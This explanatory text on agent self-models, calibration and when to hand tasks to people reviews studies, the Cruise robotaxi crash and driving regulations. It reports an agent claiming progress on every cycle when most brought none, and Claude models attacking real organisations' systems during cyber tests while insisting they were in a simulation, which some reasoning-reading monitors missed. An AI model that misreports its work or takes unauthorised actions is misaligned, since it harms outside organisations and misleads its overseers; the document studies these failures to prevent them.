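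When the context window fills up, harnesses often replace earlier text with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic's *Context windows* recommends this as the main strategy for long-running work. Unless the agent has also kept files, the summary becomes the model's only account of what it did earlier. If the summary describes the database as a test copy and omits an error message that suggested otherwise, the model can no longer detect the conflict.

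Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that lets developers cap the tokens Claude may use across a whole run, including its thinking, tool calls, tool results and output. One field sets the total, for example 64,000, and another can carry over what remains from earlier work. Tokens suit an explicit record well because software can count them exactly.

### Claimed and measured progress

Progress is harder to count, so an agent's harness often relies on a judgement of whether the last step helped. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, compared three sources for this judgement. They had an agent edit a sign-up website to get more visitors to register. In each cycle the agent proposed a change, and the harness kept it if an evaluator accepted it and reversed it otherwise. Each evaluator judged three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles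 across the three evaluators.

The visitors were simulated. Their chance of registering depended on whether the page had a clear button, how large the page was, how many steps registration took and how long the text was. The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent could not reach.

The first evaluator relied on the agent's report. The second was a stronger model that read the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. It was told to demand evidence, reject changes by default and watch for decorative additions. The third accepted a change only if the number of simulated registrations rose.

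The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of those cycles brought none. The table pools the three runs for each evaluator. The website started with an average of 33.3 registrations.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes that made things worse | Best average level | Final average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 18 | 10 (56%) | 95.0 | 76.7 |
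| Stronger model | 9 | 4 (44%) | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Registration count | 8 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In one run that relied on the agent's report, the first three changes raised registrations from 33 to 104, mainly by removing steps and adding a clear button. The agent then added an email field, a testimonial and a line about other users, and registrations fell to 91. It reported all six changes as improvements.

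The stronger model was more selective, but its verdicts were not very informative. Of the 18 changes it judged, eight brought a gain and ten did not. It accepted five of the eight and four of the ten, so its approval raised the chance that a change was an improvement only from 44% to 56%. It could detect that a change made the page larger but couldn't predict how visitors would respond.

Park and Choi then gave the agent a task with five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. The stronger model now accepted no unproductive changes. The evaluator that relied on the agent's own report still accepted every change, although half of them achieved nothing. A capable judge can therefore replace an outside measurement when the work contains the evidence and the judge checks it.

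The third evaluator's zero follows from its rule, so it isn't a finding. The better results also seem to come from that rule rather than from the details the evaluator passed on. When the researchers told the agent only whether each change had been accepted, without the registration figures, the final average was 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback.

This was a small pilot with one agent model, and its error rates depend on how the researchers programmed the visitors. They also broadened their definition of a false acceptance after registering their plans. The original definition counted only changes with exactly zero effect, and under it all three evaluators would have had no false acceptances. Including losses makes sense, since a loss is worse than no change, but changing the definition after registration makes the results exploratory.

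The registration count was also an imperfect measure of progress. It rose when the agent removed email verification. The stronger model had rejected such a change because it would add unverified users, which many website owners would consider a good reason. An outside measurement prevents an agent from inventing progress, but someone still has to choose one that matches the goal.

### A simulation connected to real systems

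An agent can also be wrong about its surroundings. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found the first three by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The prompts described a fictional exercise without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models therefore started with a false explicit description of their surroundings, and no part of the harness checked it during runs that lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

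In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in September, acknowledging that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. In a fuller analysis, it found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5.

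Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its steps. In 72% it described the results as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address the question. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because nobody had asked the original model whether the system was real. But a failure to consider the question cannot explain the 72% of steps in which the model described the results as simulated.

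A calculation shows how a false belief can survive so much evidence. Suppose an agent is initially 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees ten independent signs that are each twice as likely in a real system as in a simulation. The odds that the system is real should rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99, a probability of about 91%. But if the agent assumes that an elaborate simulation would be just as likely to produce each sign, the odds stay at 1:99 however many signs it sees.

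Anthropic also paused copies of the transcript at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to a harmful plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. The rate later fell almost to zero, then jumped to about 40% after a compaction shortened the context. Since the surroundings had not changed, the shift must have come from the text the model was reading.

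Better information did not always change the model's actions. At one point in the transcript, adding signs of a real system raised the share of replies stating that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still continued with out-of-scope actions about 45% of the time, as before. Explicitly stating that the system was live and on the public internet stopped the model from following its original route, although in 22% of trials it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

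The position of a warning also mattered. The model stopped in 90% of trials when a reminder of the task's permitted scope was the last item in the context, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came after the reminder. A fact about the surroundings can thus remain in the context but lose much of its influence within a few turns. Models that grow more confident during a task they will fail may have a similar problem, though these experiments did not test that.

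The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its error and stopped, but when Anthropic reran the transcript from earlier points, the model usually continued. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise permitted it to attack the company. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed.

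Some of Anthropic's monitoring programs had the same weakness as Park and Choi's stronger model. New monitors that read models' written reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they classified the surroundings as simulated based on that reasoning. Monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of trials, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after saying that their surroundings were simulated. This was true in the tests, so the results are a poor guide to what the models would do if it were false.

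### The Cruise collision

The same kind of failure can occur in a system with an explicit, engineered record. In San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit the pedestrian, ran them over and stopped. It then began to pull over with the pedestrian trapped underneath.

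Cruise (2024) published a redacted engineering report it commissioned from the consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined data from that report and an accompanying legal report into a single timeline.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software records a collision with the taxi's side |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging the pedestrian |
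| 3.8 | A wheel spins because the pedestrian's body resists the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and find the taxi already moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, about 20 feet from where it first stopped |

The taxi's software chose its response partly according to where it estimated the impact had occurred. Its estimate of the pedestrian's position was inaccurate, so it classified the impact as a side collision and tried to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software calculated that the taxi had to move. If either the position estimate or the map had been right, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was.

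Footage from a side camera contradicted the software's classification, showing the pedestrian's lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them, so the detection had no effect on the decision to move. Exponent observed that an alert human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and investigated before driving on.

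The taxi stopped because of a check on its own motion. Cruise's software ranked malfunctions in five "degraded states" by how well the vehicle could still drive, and the mismatched wheel rotation put the taxi in one of them. The check could not identify a trapped person, but it detected that the vehicle was not moving as it should. According to Koopman, the taxi might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The case supports designing self-models that can register a problem without identifying its cause, as an "unknown" fault mode does. But the check took four seconds to stop the manoeuvre, and the taxi took another three to come to rest.

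The degraded states covered malfunctions, but Exponent found no hardware or software failure, and every component was apparently working as designed before the collision. A record of component health can therefore be accurate while the system's picture of its surroundings is badly wrong.

Koopman also criticises how the software handled the pedestrian before the impact. It had tracked them for about 36 seconds, but it lost the track after the other car hit them and then recognised them only intermittently. A person who has just been hit a few feet away is almost certainly still nearby. Deleting an object because the sensors have lost it treats the person as absent when only their position is unknown. Koopman recommends that a vehicle should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it.

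Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 copies of the software. The company estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It developed an update to the collision detection software that would have kept the taxi stationary. The update corrects the response to a known kind of collision, but the next misclassification may have a different cause.

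### Letting evidence correct the record

Mythos 5 and the taxi both received evidence in time that their state records were wrong, but it did not change the entry that controlled the action. Engineers usually worry more about a self-model drifting because its updates come too slowly. The accuracy of a state record depends on its connection to the world, and that connection must let contradictory evidence overrule the record.

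For the migration, the harness could query the database server for its identity before any command that deletes data, and block the command if the server is not the registered test copy, regardless of what the model has concluded. After each table, it could compare the number of rows in the old and new copies before marking the table as finished. For an exercise that is supposed to be offline, it could try to reach an outside address before the agent starts. When the model has to use the result of one of these checks, the experiments with Mythos 5 suggest placing that result immediately before the decision rather than at the start of a long session.

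*State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a general design along these lines. The model suggests actions and changes to the record, but only the surrounding software can carry them out. The software then observes the result, analyses how it differed from the prediction and plans again. When recovering from an error, it also restores the context that the model will read next, since correcting a database entry does little good if the model's summary still contains the old value. The paper is conceptual and reports no test of whether agents built this way make fewer mistakes.

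Such checks also block useful work. Park and Choi point out that a rule requiring a measured gain would reject routine maintenance and any plan that has to make things worse before improving them. Real registrations also arrive late and vary by chance, so the rule would sometimes reject a good change for lack of data. A vehicle that stops at every conflicting reading can block traffic, and Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier stranded robotaxis may have influenced Cruise's decision to make its vehicles pull over automatically.

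Checks take much less time overall if the strictest ones apply only to rare actions that are hard to undo. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any detected collision. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened. Collisions are rare enough that such waits would hardly affect traffic. Commands that delete a table are also rare compared with those that read one, so a coding agent could wait for a check before each deletion without losing much time.

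## Deciding when to hand a task over

Waiting for a check before each deletion protects the database, but the agent may still be the wrong one to do the migration. Someone has to decide whether it should go ahead or hand the job to a person or a stronger system. That decision requires an estimate of the agent's chance of success and a rule for turning the estimate into an action. The rule is simple, but the less accurate the estimate is, the less reliable the decision will be.

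### The cost of asking and the cost of an error

Suppose that asking a person costs c, mostly in that person's time, and that an error nobody catches costs w. If the agent is right with probability p, acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p)w. Asking costs c, assuming the person always gets it right. The agent should therefore hand over when c < (1 − p)w, which rearranges to

p < 1 − c/w.

Suppose an engineer takes 15 minutes to review a migration and an hour to repair a bad one. An agent should then act without review only if it is more than 75% likely to be right, since at 75% the expected repair time equals the review time. An agent that is right 65% of the time but believes it is right 80% of the time will act, which leads to an expected 21 minutes of repair (0.35 × 60) when a review would have taken 15. An agent that is right 85% of the time but believes it is right 70% of the time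 will ask for a 15-minute review, when acting would have led to an expected 9 minutes of repair (0.15 × 60). Each agent wastes an average of 6 minutes of the engineer's time per task.

Small errors in the estimate matter little, because they change the decision only for tasks near the threshold, where acting and asking cost about the same. Suppose the agent's true chances of success are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. With accurate estimates, the average cost is 0.75c per task. If the agent adds 0.15 to every estimate, the average cost rises to 0.84c. If it adds 0.25, it never asks, and the average cost is c, which saves nothing over asking every time. Several models in the tests of in-advance confidence overestimated their chances by more than 0.25.

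The threshold rises with the harm an error would do. If losing the production database is 1,000 times as bad as asking, the agent should act alone only if its chance of success is at least 99.9%. An agent that estimates its chances from past outcomes, as (s + 1)/(n + 2), would need 998 successes without a failure to reach that figure. Few agents will have such a record for one kind of task, so it is simpler to always ask before an action that risks losing the database. Automatic checks lower the threshold. If tests catch half of all errors before they do any damage, the average harm from an error falls from 4c to 2c, and the threshold falls to 0.5.

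Reviewers make mistakes too. If the reviewer is right with probability q, the expected loss from asking is c + (1 − q)w, and the threshold becomes q − c/w. With q = 0.9 and w = 4c, the threshold is 0.65. An agent that is right 65% of the time would have the same expected loss, 1.4c, whether it acted or asked.

### The thresholds models use by default

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured when language models hand a decision to a person if they aren't told how serious an error would be. Eight models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each question included a sentence stating how accurate a simple statistical rule had been on similar cases. For example, the rule might be 91% accurate for loan applicants with a credit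 score above 700. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person.

All the models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their escalation rates differed widely. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's rates to find what they call its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column of the table shows how costly an error would have to be for that threshold to be right, calculated by applying the cost rule in reverse.

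| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1c |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3c |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3c |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7c |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11c |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5c |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite cost |

A threshold above 100% means that, by the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the signal were perfectly accurate. No threshold is wrong in itself, since the prompts did not mention costs. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get an agent that escalates far less often, even if nobody had decided that errors now cost less. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold.

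To find out how accurate the models believed themselves to be, the researchers removed the signal. If a model then escalated 30% of cases, the same share as when the signal gave an accuracy of 85%, they took 85% as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The method is imprecise because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as the stated accuracy rose.

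Averages hid much of the error in the models' self-estimates. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan applications and up to 27 points too high on some comments. A model's confidence also did not predict how cautious it was. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, and still tended to ask. A developer therefore has to measure both a model's calibration and its threshold for asking.

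The study treats the person's answer as correct. This is reasonable for a viewer's taste in films, but a hotel manager can't know whether a guest will cancel. When q, the probability that the person is right, is well below 1, the best threshold is lower than the study's formula gives, and some of the more cautious models would be asking too often.

### Teaching a model the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to move two models to a threshold of 75%, the correct one for w = 4c. They told the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, let them reason for longer, or did both. The table shows how often each model's decisions followed the cost rule.

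| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Either change helped GPT-5-mini, but Qwen needed both. With more reasoning alone, Qwen's predictions improved but it also escalated less, so its decisions were no better overall. The runs with extra reasoning used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so those figures are less precise.

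Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that take the accuracy from the signal, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of asking. For instance, an accuracy of 91% leaves a 9% chance of error, so at w = 4c the expected cost of acting is 0.36c and the model should act. After training on three of the four tasks, the model made between 98.3% and 100% of its decisions correctly, including on the film task, which it had not trained on.

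Without the signal, the trained model decided correctly about 84% of the time on the two tasks tested. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy estimate, usually choosing a figure between 75% and 85%. The 84% overstates the model's ability because it averages over six cost ratios, with thresholds from 0.5 to 0.98. An estimate in that range always means acting at the lowest threshold and asking at the four highest, so a model that always assumed 80% would make the same decisions at those five thresholds. At w = 4c, where a wrong estimate matters most, the trained model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

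A model can thus learn the rule and apply it to a new task, but it does not learn how accurate it is by learning the rule. In this study, the signal served as an explicit record by putting past accuracy on similar cases into the model's context just before the decision. A harness could generate the same sentence from a capability profile. It could also do the comparison itself in one line of code, which would let operators change c and w without retraining.

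### Deciding partway through an answer

If there is no record for the task, the estimate may have to come from the model as it works. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) presents a method for a small "junior" model that can pass its task to a larger "senior" one. MetaCogAgent also delegates tasks between agents, so a handover need not go to a person.

The junior's average success rate on such tasks serves as the initial estimate of its chance of success. As the junior writes, a program measures its uncertainty at each token, for example by how evenly it spread its probability over the possible next tokens, and updates the estimate. Past runs with known outcomes determine how much each reading counts. If a reading was twice as common in failed runs as in successful ones, it halves the odds of success. If the estimate starts at 60% (odds of 3:2), one such reading lowers it to 43%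 (3:4) and another lowers it to 27% (3:8). This calculation treats the readings as independent, which Shaikh acknowledges is false for real text.

Let b be the current estimate, q the senior's success rate, γ the cost of escalating, L the cost of a wrong answer, κ the cost of each further token, and T − t the number of tokens left. Escalating now costs γ + (1 − q)L, and finishing the answer costs (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L. The junior should therefore escalate when

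b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

At the last token, this rule is the same as the one for a fallible reviewer, with γ in place of c and L in place of w. The threshold is higher earlier in the answer because stopping then also avoids generating the remaining tokens.

The formula compares escalating now with finishing the answer. It leaves out the option of writing one more token before deciding, which takes little compute and provides new information. In a simulation with 40-token answers, the threshold began at 0.83, so the junior escalated 62% of tasks at the first token. Shaikh also calculated a schedule of thresholds backwards from the last token, accounting for the value of waiting. These thresholds stayed below 0.1 until the final token, then jumped to 0.75. The schedule produced 96.0% correct answers, compared with 93.4% for the simple formula, and cost less.

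Much of the paper concerns calibration. With the simple threshold, the average loss from imperfect estimates is at most L times the average gap between the program's estimate and the best estimate that the readings allow. Confident errors are the most damaging. When the simulation gave 30% of the junior's failures the readings of a success, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The junior's escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, because the misleading readings hid its need for help. Calibrated estimates can still fail to tell one task from another, so Shaikh recommends minimising the average squared error, which penalises both this failure and poor calibration.

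A test with real models used 257 short Python tasks. The junior, a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 62.3% of them, and the senior, with 7 billion, solved 80.9%. With a constant threshold of 0.5, the junior escalated 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and the pair solved 74.7%. Escalating the same share at random would have solved about 69%. Escalating exactly the junior's 97 failures (38% of the tasks) would have solved only 83.3%, because the senior also failed 43 of them. The estimate therefore achieved roughly 40% of the possible improvement over random choice.

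Shaikh reports that the pair generated slightly fewer tokens in total than the junior working alone, because it abandoned many answers early. But each token from the senior takes several times as much computation as one from the junior, so the pair would still use more computation overall. Letting the junior finish every answer before deciding whether to hand it over took 41% more tokens than the junior alone to reach about the same accuracy.

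Shaikh published three predictions before the test. The first was that the method would beat both deciding after the answer and choosing a model beforehand. It beat deciding after the answer, but the test did not include choosing a model beforehand. The second was that the estimate would become better at separating successes from failures as the answer progressed, and its AUROC rose almost steadily from 0.51 to 0.76. This creates a dilemma, because the estimate is most informative when there is least work left to save. The third prediction, that the advantage shrinks as calibration worsens, has not been tested on real models, and neither has the schedule that accounts for the value of waiting. The main argument about calibration therefore rests on the proof and the simulation.

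### Learning from approvals and corrections

An agent can also learn from people's responses where it needs help. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives a robot four levels of autonomy. A person may do the action for it, approve the action first, watch and intervene if necessary, or leave the robot alone. An autonomy profile lists the levels allowed for each action in each situation. The robot learns how likely people are to approve, reject or override each action, and plans the route to its goal with the lowest total penalty, including a penalty for human help. A follow-up, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), states as a formal condition that the plan must never use a level the profile does not allow.

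The robot can't extend its own permissions. When it has reason to expect that a new level of autonomy would be more efficient, it has to ask a person before trying it. Basich and colleagues recommend starting with strict limits where failure would cause serious harm, such as near pedestrians, and looser limits elsewhere.

They tested the design on a simulated delivery robot that had to cross roads and open doors on a campus. The table shows the share of its actions at each level as it repeated one delivery.

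| Level of autonomy | First delivery | After 25 | After 100 | After 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person acts | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Approval first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Alone | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By the end, the robot no longer asked for approval and either acted alone or left the action to a person. It needed about 275 responses from people to learn this, or about 375 when the deliveries varied. People gave all of these responses while providing help the robot would have needed anyway.

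The robot learns what people will let it do, which can differ from what it is able to do. Basich and colleagues therefore define competence as a property of the robot and the person together, so a supervisor who underestimates the robot makes the system less competent. A supervisor who approves everything is more dangerous, because the robot will learn that it needs no help. The simulation did not test this, because its supervisor answered consistently.

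The reference-class problem can also arise when the robot cannot perceive why people respond as they do. For example, it might be able to push doors open but not pull them, and be unable to tell the two kinds apart. If a supervisor approves only the push doors, the answers will seem random to the robot, and it will keep needing help at every door.

### Handing over a moving car

Vehicle regulators mostly specify in advance when a system may operate, rather than estimating its competence from experience. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways. The original rules, which took effect in January 2021, limited these cars to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

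The system may drive only while all of the following conditions hold. The road must exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The surroundings must be suitable, the system must continuously check itself and find no failure, and the driver must be in the seat, belted and available. If any condition stops holding, the car must issue a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. Engineers call the conditions under which a driving system is meant to work its operational design domain.

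Such a list is an explicit self-model because the car measures most of the entries as it drives and acts on the results. For example, it has to lower its maximum speed when the range of its sensors drops. A list is easier to inspect and test than a probability, but it can miss what its designers did not foresee, as the Cruise taxi's record of component health did.

The regulation also specifies the handover itself:

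| Time after the demand starts | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Asks the driver to take over, keeps driving, and switches off films or other entertainment on its screens |
| By 4 s | Makes the warning more insistent |
| From 10 s | If the driver has not responded, begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop with its hazard lights on |
| After stopping | Stays where it is until a person moves it |

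After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once. For an event known in advance, such as its motorway exit, it has to request a takeover early enough to stop before reaching it even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at the normal braking limit of 4 m/s², so it has to make the request at least 524 metres before the exit, unless it slows down first.

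If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve by itself. This fits the cost rule, because the receiver's chance of success, q, depends on how much time they have. A driver who looks up from a film one second before an impact has almost no chance of avoiding it, so the car should act even if its own chances are poor.

The United Nations has since extended this approach to driverless vehicles. Its vehicle standards forum adopted the new regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the regulation as relying less on pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring vehicles in use and on a safety case, the manufacturer's documented argument that the vehicle is safe. Manufacturers also have to describe the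 operational design domain and use monitoring results to refine their list of hazards, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft of a companion regulation. The design domain can thus become a record that the manufacturer, rather than the car, keeps up to date.

When a vehicle has no driver, someone else has to take over. A British proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers instructions from road safety agents, such as to pull over or avoid a certain road. Depending on its type, the vehicle could pass control to a "fallback user", get help from a remote operator, or let the road safety agent drive.

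### What the receiver needs

A handover should give the person taking over enough time and the relevant context, and it needs a safe fallback in case they do not respond. Regulation 157 requires the car to check continuously that its driver could take over. The car must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. The car therefore has a small model of the driver as well as one of itself. A coding agent could similarly check whether an engineer is on duty before starting work that may need one.

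An engineer who takes over a migration from an agent sees only what the agent passes on. In Shaikh's design, the junior model hands the senior model its partial reasoning, the results of its tool calls and any evidence it has retrieved, all as text, since different models can't read each other's activations. The receiver has to read this material, which adds to c, the penalty for asking. A clear summary lowers c and so makes it worthwhile to ask more often.

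The receiver also has to know that a handover has taken place. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, point out that in many current systems, an agent's decision not to proceed can look the same as a timeout. Their draft standard makes abstaining and escalating separate message types, and keeps a permanent log of who assigned the task, what evidence the agent used and what the person changed. All three work for the company that developed the standard, which is a specification, and they give no evidence that people make better decisions with it. The log would at least supply outcomes for a capability profile, since each correction records a case where the agent was wrong.

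A safe fallback is easiest to arrange before the work starts. If the agent asks whether to begin the migration and nobody answers, it can leave the database alone. If it asks when 12 of 22 tables have moved and the application is offline, waiting does harm. Basich and colleagues built this difference into a simulated car that has to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. The car may stop and ask for approval before it pulls out. Once it is in the oncoming lane, stopping to wait is no longer safe, so a person has to watch and take control if necessary. The agent should ask before it starts the migration, or the harness should ensure that the old tables can be restored at any point.

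### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed field data on agents that stop to ask for clarification. In about 500,000 sessions, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

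Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Complex tasks also contain more choices for the user to make, so an agent with no sense of its own ability could still ask more questions about them. The most common reasons for stopping support this explanation:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
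|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

In most of these categories, the agent lacks something that only the user can supply, such as a preference or a password, and it carries on once it has the answer. Asking is worthwhile in these cases at almost any level of ability, because the answer raises p. No category covers cases where the agent asks because it judges that it is likely to fail. The shares are approximate because Claude sorted the reasons into categories.

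Users also rely less on manual approval as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, so Anthropic interprets the change as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. It advises against rules that require a person to approve every action. A system that learns from approvals could misread this trend, since users' greater trust may reflect either better work or habit.

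A separate program can decide when to involve a person. The code editor Cursor uses a classifier to review its agent's actions. When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. About 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers previously had about 40% of actions blocked, but the two figures are not directly comparable because one counts chats and the other counts actions. The classifier judges an action's risk rather than the agent's chance of success, so it estimates w more than p.

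This may be the more practical quantity to start with, because few actions have a very high w. Among nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public interface, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An agent that asked before each of these would ask a person eight questions per 1,000 calls, few enough to read each one properly. Claude made these classifications too, and it saw each call without the rest of the session, so it may have missed actions that became irreversible only in combination.

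## Language-model agents with an explicit self-model, and what it adds

An agent needs to know its success rate, its permissions and its progress to decide whether to start a migration, continue it or hand it over. SARSI (self-aware recursively self-improving agents), which Yang proposed in July 2026, would keep these facts in one self-model. Nobody has built it, so evidence of what such a self-model adds has to come from systems that implement parts of SARSI.

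### What the self-model contains

The table shows the design's eleven fields. The example entries describe the agent that is migrating a database. The last column follows Yang's specification.

| Field | Example entry | Source of the authoritative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Migration agent, version 3 | Signed manifest and release registry |
| Goals | Move 22 tables without losing a row | Contracts set by the owner |
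| Scope | Schema changes, but not user accounts | Signed scope contract and routing policy |
| Competence | Migrations: 1 success in 5 | Hidden benchmarks and checked task outcomes |
| Limits of knowledge | "This is the test copy": assumed | Store of claims and their origins |
| Uncertainty | 47% chance of success | Calibration models and past outcomes |
| Task state | 12 of 22 tables moved | Scheduler and task database |
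| Tools and authority | May write to the test server until 18:00 | Policy engine, tool registry and credential service |
| Relationships | Questions go to the engineer on duty | Owner's communication policy |
| History | Version 2 lost its export tool | Audit log and evaluation reports |
| Improvement process | A new test suite should cut failures | Improvement manager and release tests |

The last column reflects the design's most important rule, which is that schedulers, registries and test results, not the language model, supply the authoritative entries. The model may propose changes, but a program outside it validates each one before writing it. Even if the model concludes that the migration is finished, the task database still shows 12 of 22 tables. According to Yang, the main way such an agent could fail is by describing itself fluently but inaccurately.

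A conventional program gives the model only the entries in the record that matter for the current task, each with a pointer to its source. Every important claim also has a status, such as observed, computed, inferred or assumed, and a next step for checking it. In the July accident with Prisma, the belief that the connection led to a scratch copy would have been marked "assumed", with a query to the server as the next step.

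Yang suggests representing competence at each kind of task with a beta distribution, which has one parameter that grows with successes and another that grows with failures. Starting both at 1 gives the (s + 1)/(n + 2) estimate used earlier. Results on similar tasks can be given a weight below 1. If each of the coding agent's 15 other database tasks has a weight of one third, the estimate for migrations rises to 0.47, as it did with the five imaginary migrations. Choosing that weight is still a judgement, so the reference-class problem remains.

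The agent's stated confidence is only one input to the final estimate of its chance of success. To choose an action, the agent multiplies that estimate by the value of succeeding, then subtracts the risk and the cost. Permissions are separate from this calculation, so an agent without permission to delete a table can't do so, however valuable the deletion appears.

These rules protect the record from the model's mistakes but not from mistakes by the other writers. For example, a scheduler that marks a table as moved when the copy command ends, without counting rows, can write a false entry that the model cannot correct. Yang predicts that agents with such a record will be better at assigning tasks, estimating their chances and recovering from errors than agents that infer their identity and abilities from the context alone. This prediction is still untested.

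### Mixing stated confidence with a track record

Wang and Shu (2026), in *MetaCogAgent*, built a much smaller self-model that holds only success rates. Their system has three GPT-4 agents with different instructions, one each for reasoning, retrieving knowledge and coding. A dispatcher gives them tasks in turn without looking at the content. Before starting a task, an agent rates its confidence, and the harness combines this rating, v, with the agent's recorded success rate on that kind of task, p:

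c = 0.6v + 0.4p

If the score c is at least 0.5, the agent normally does the task. If c is lower, the other two agents rate themselves the same way, and the one with the higher score takes over if that score is at least 0.5. If neither agent reaches 0.5, all three answer and the harness takes a weighted vote.

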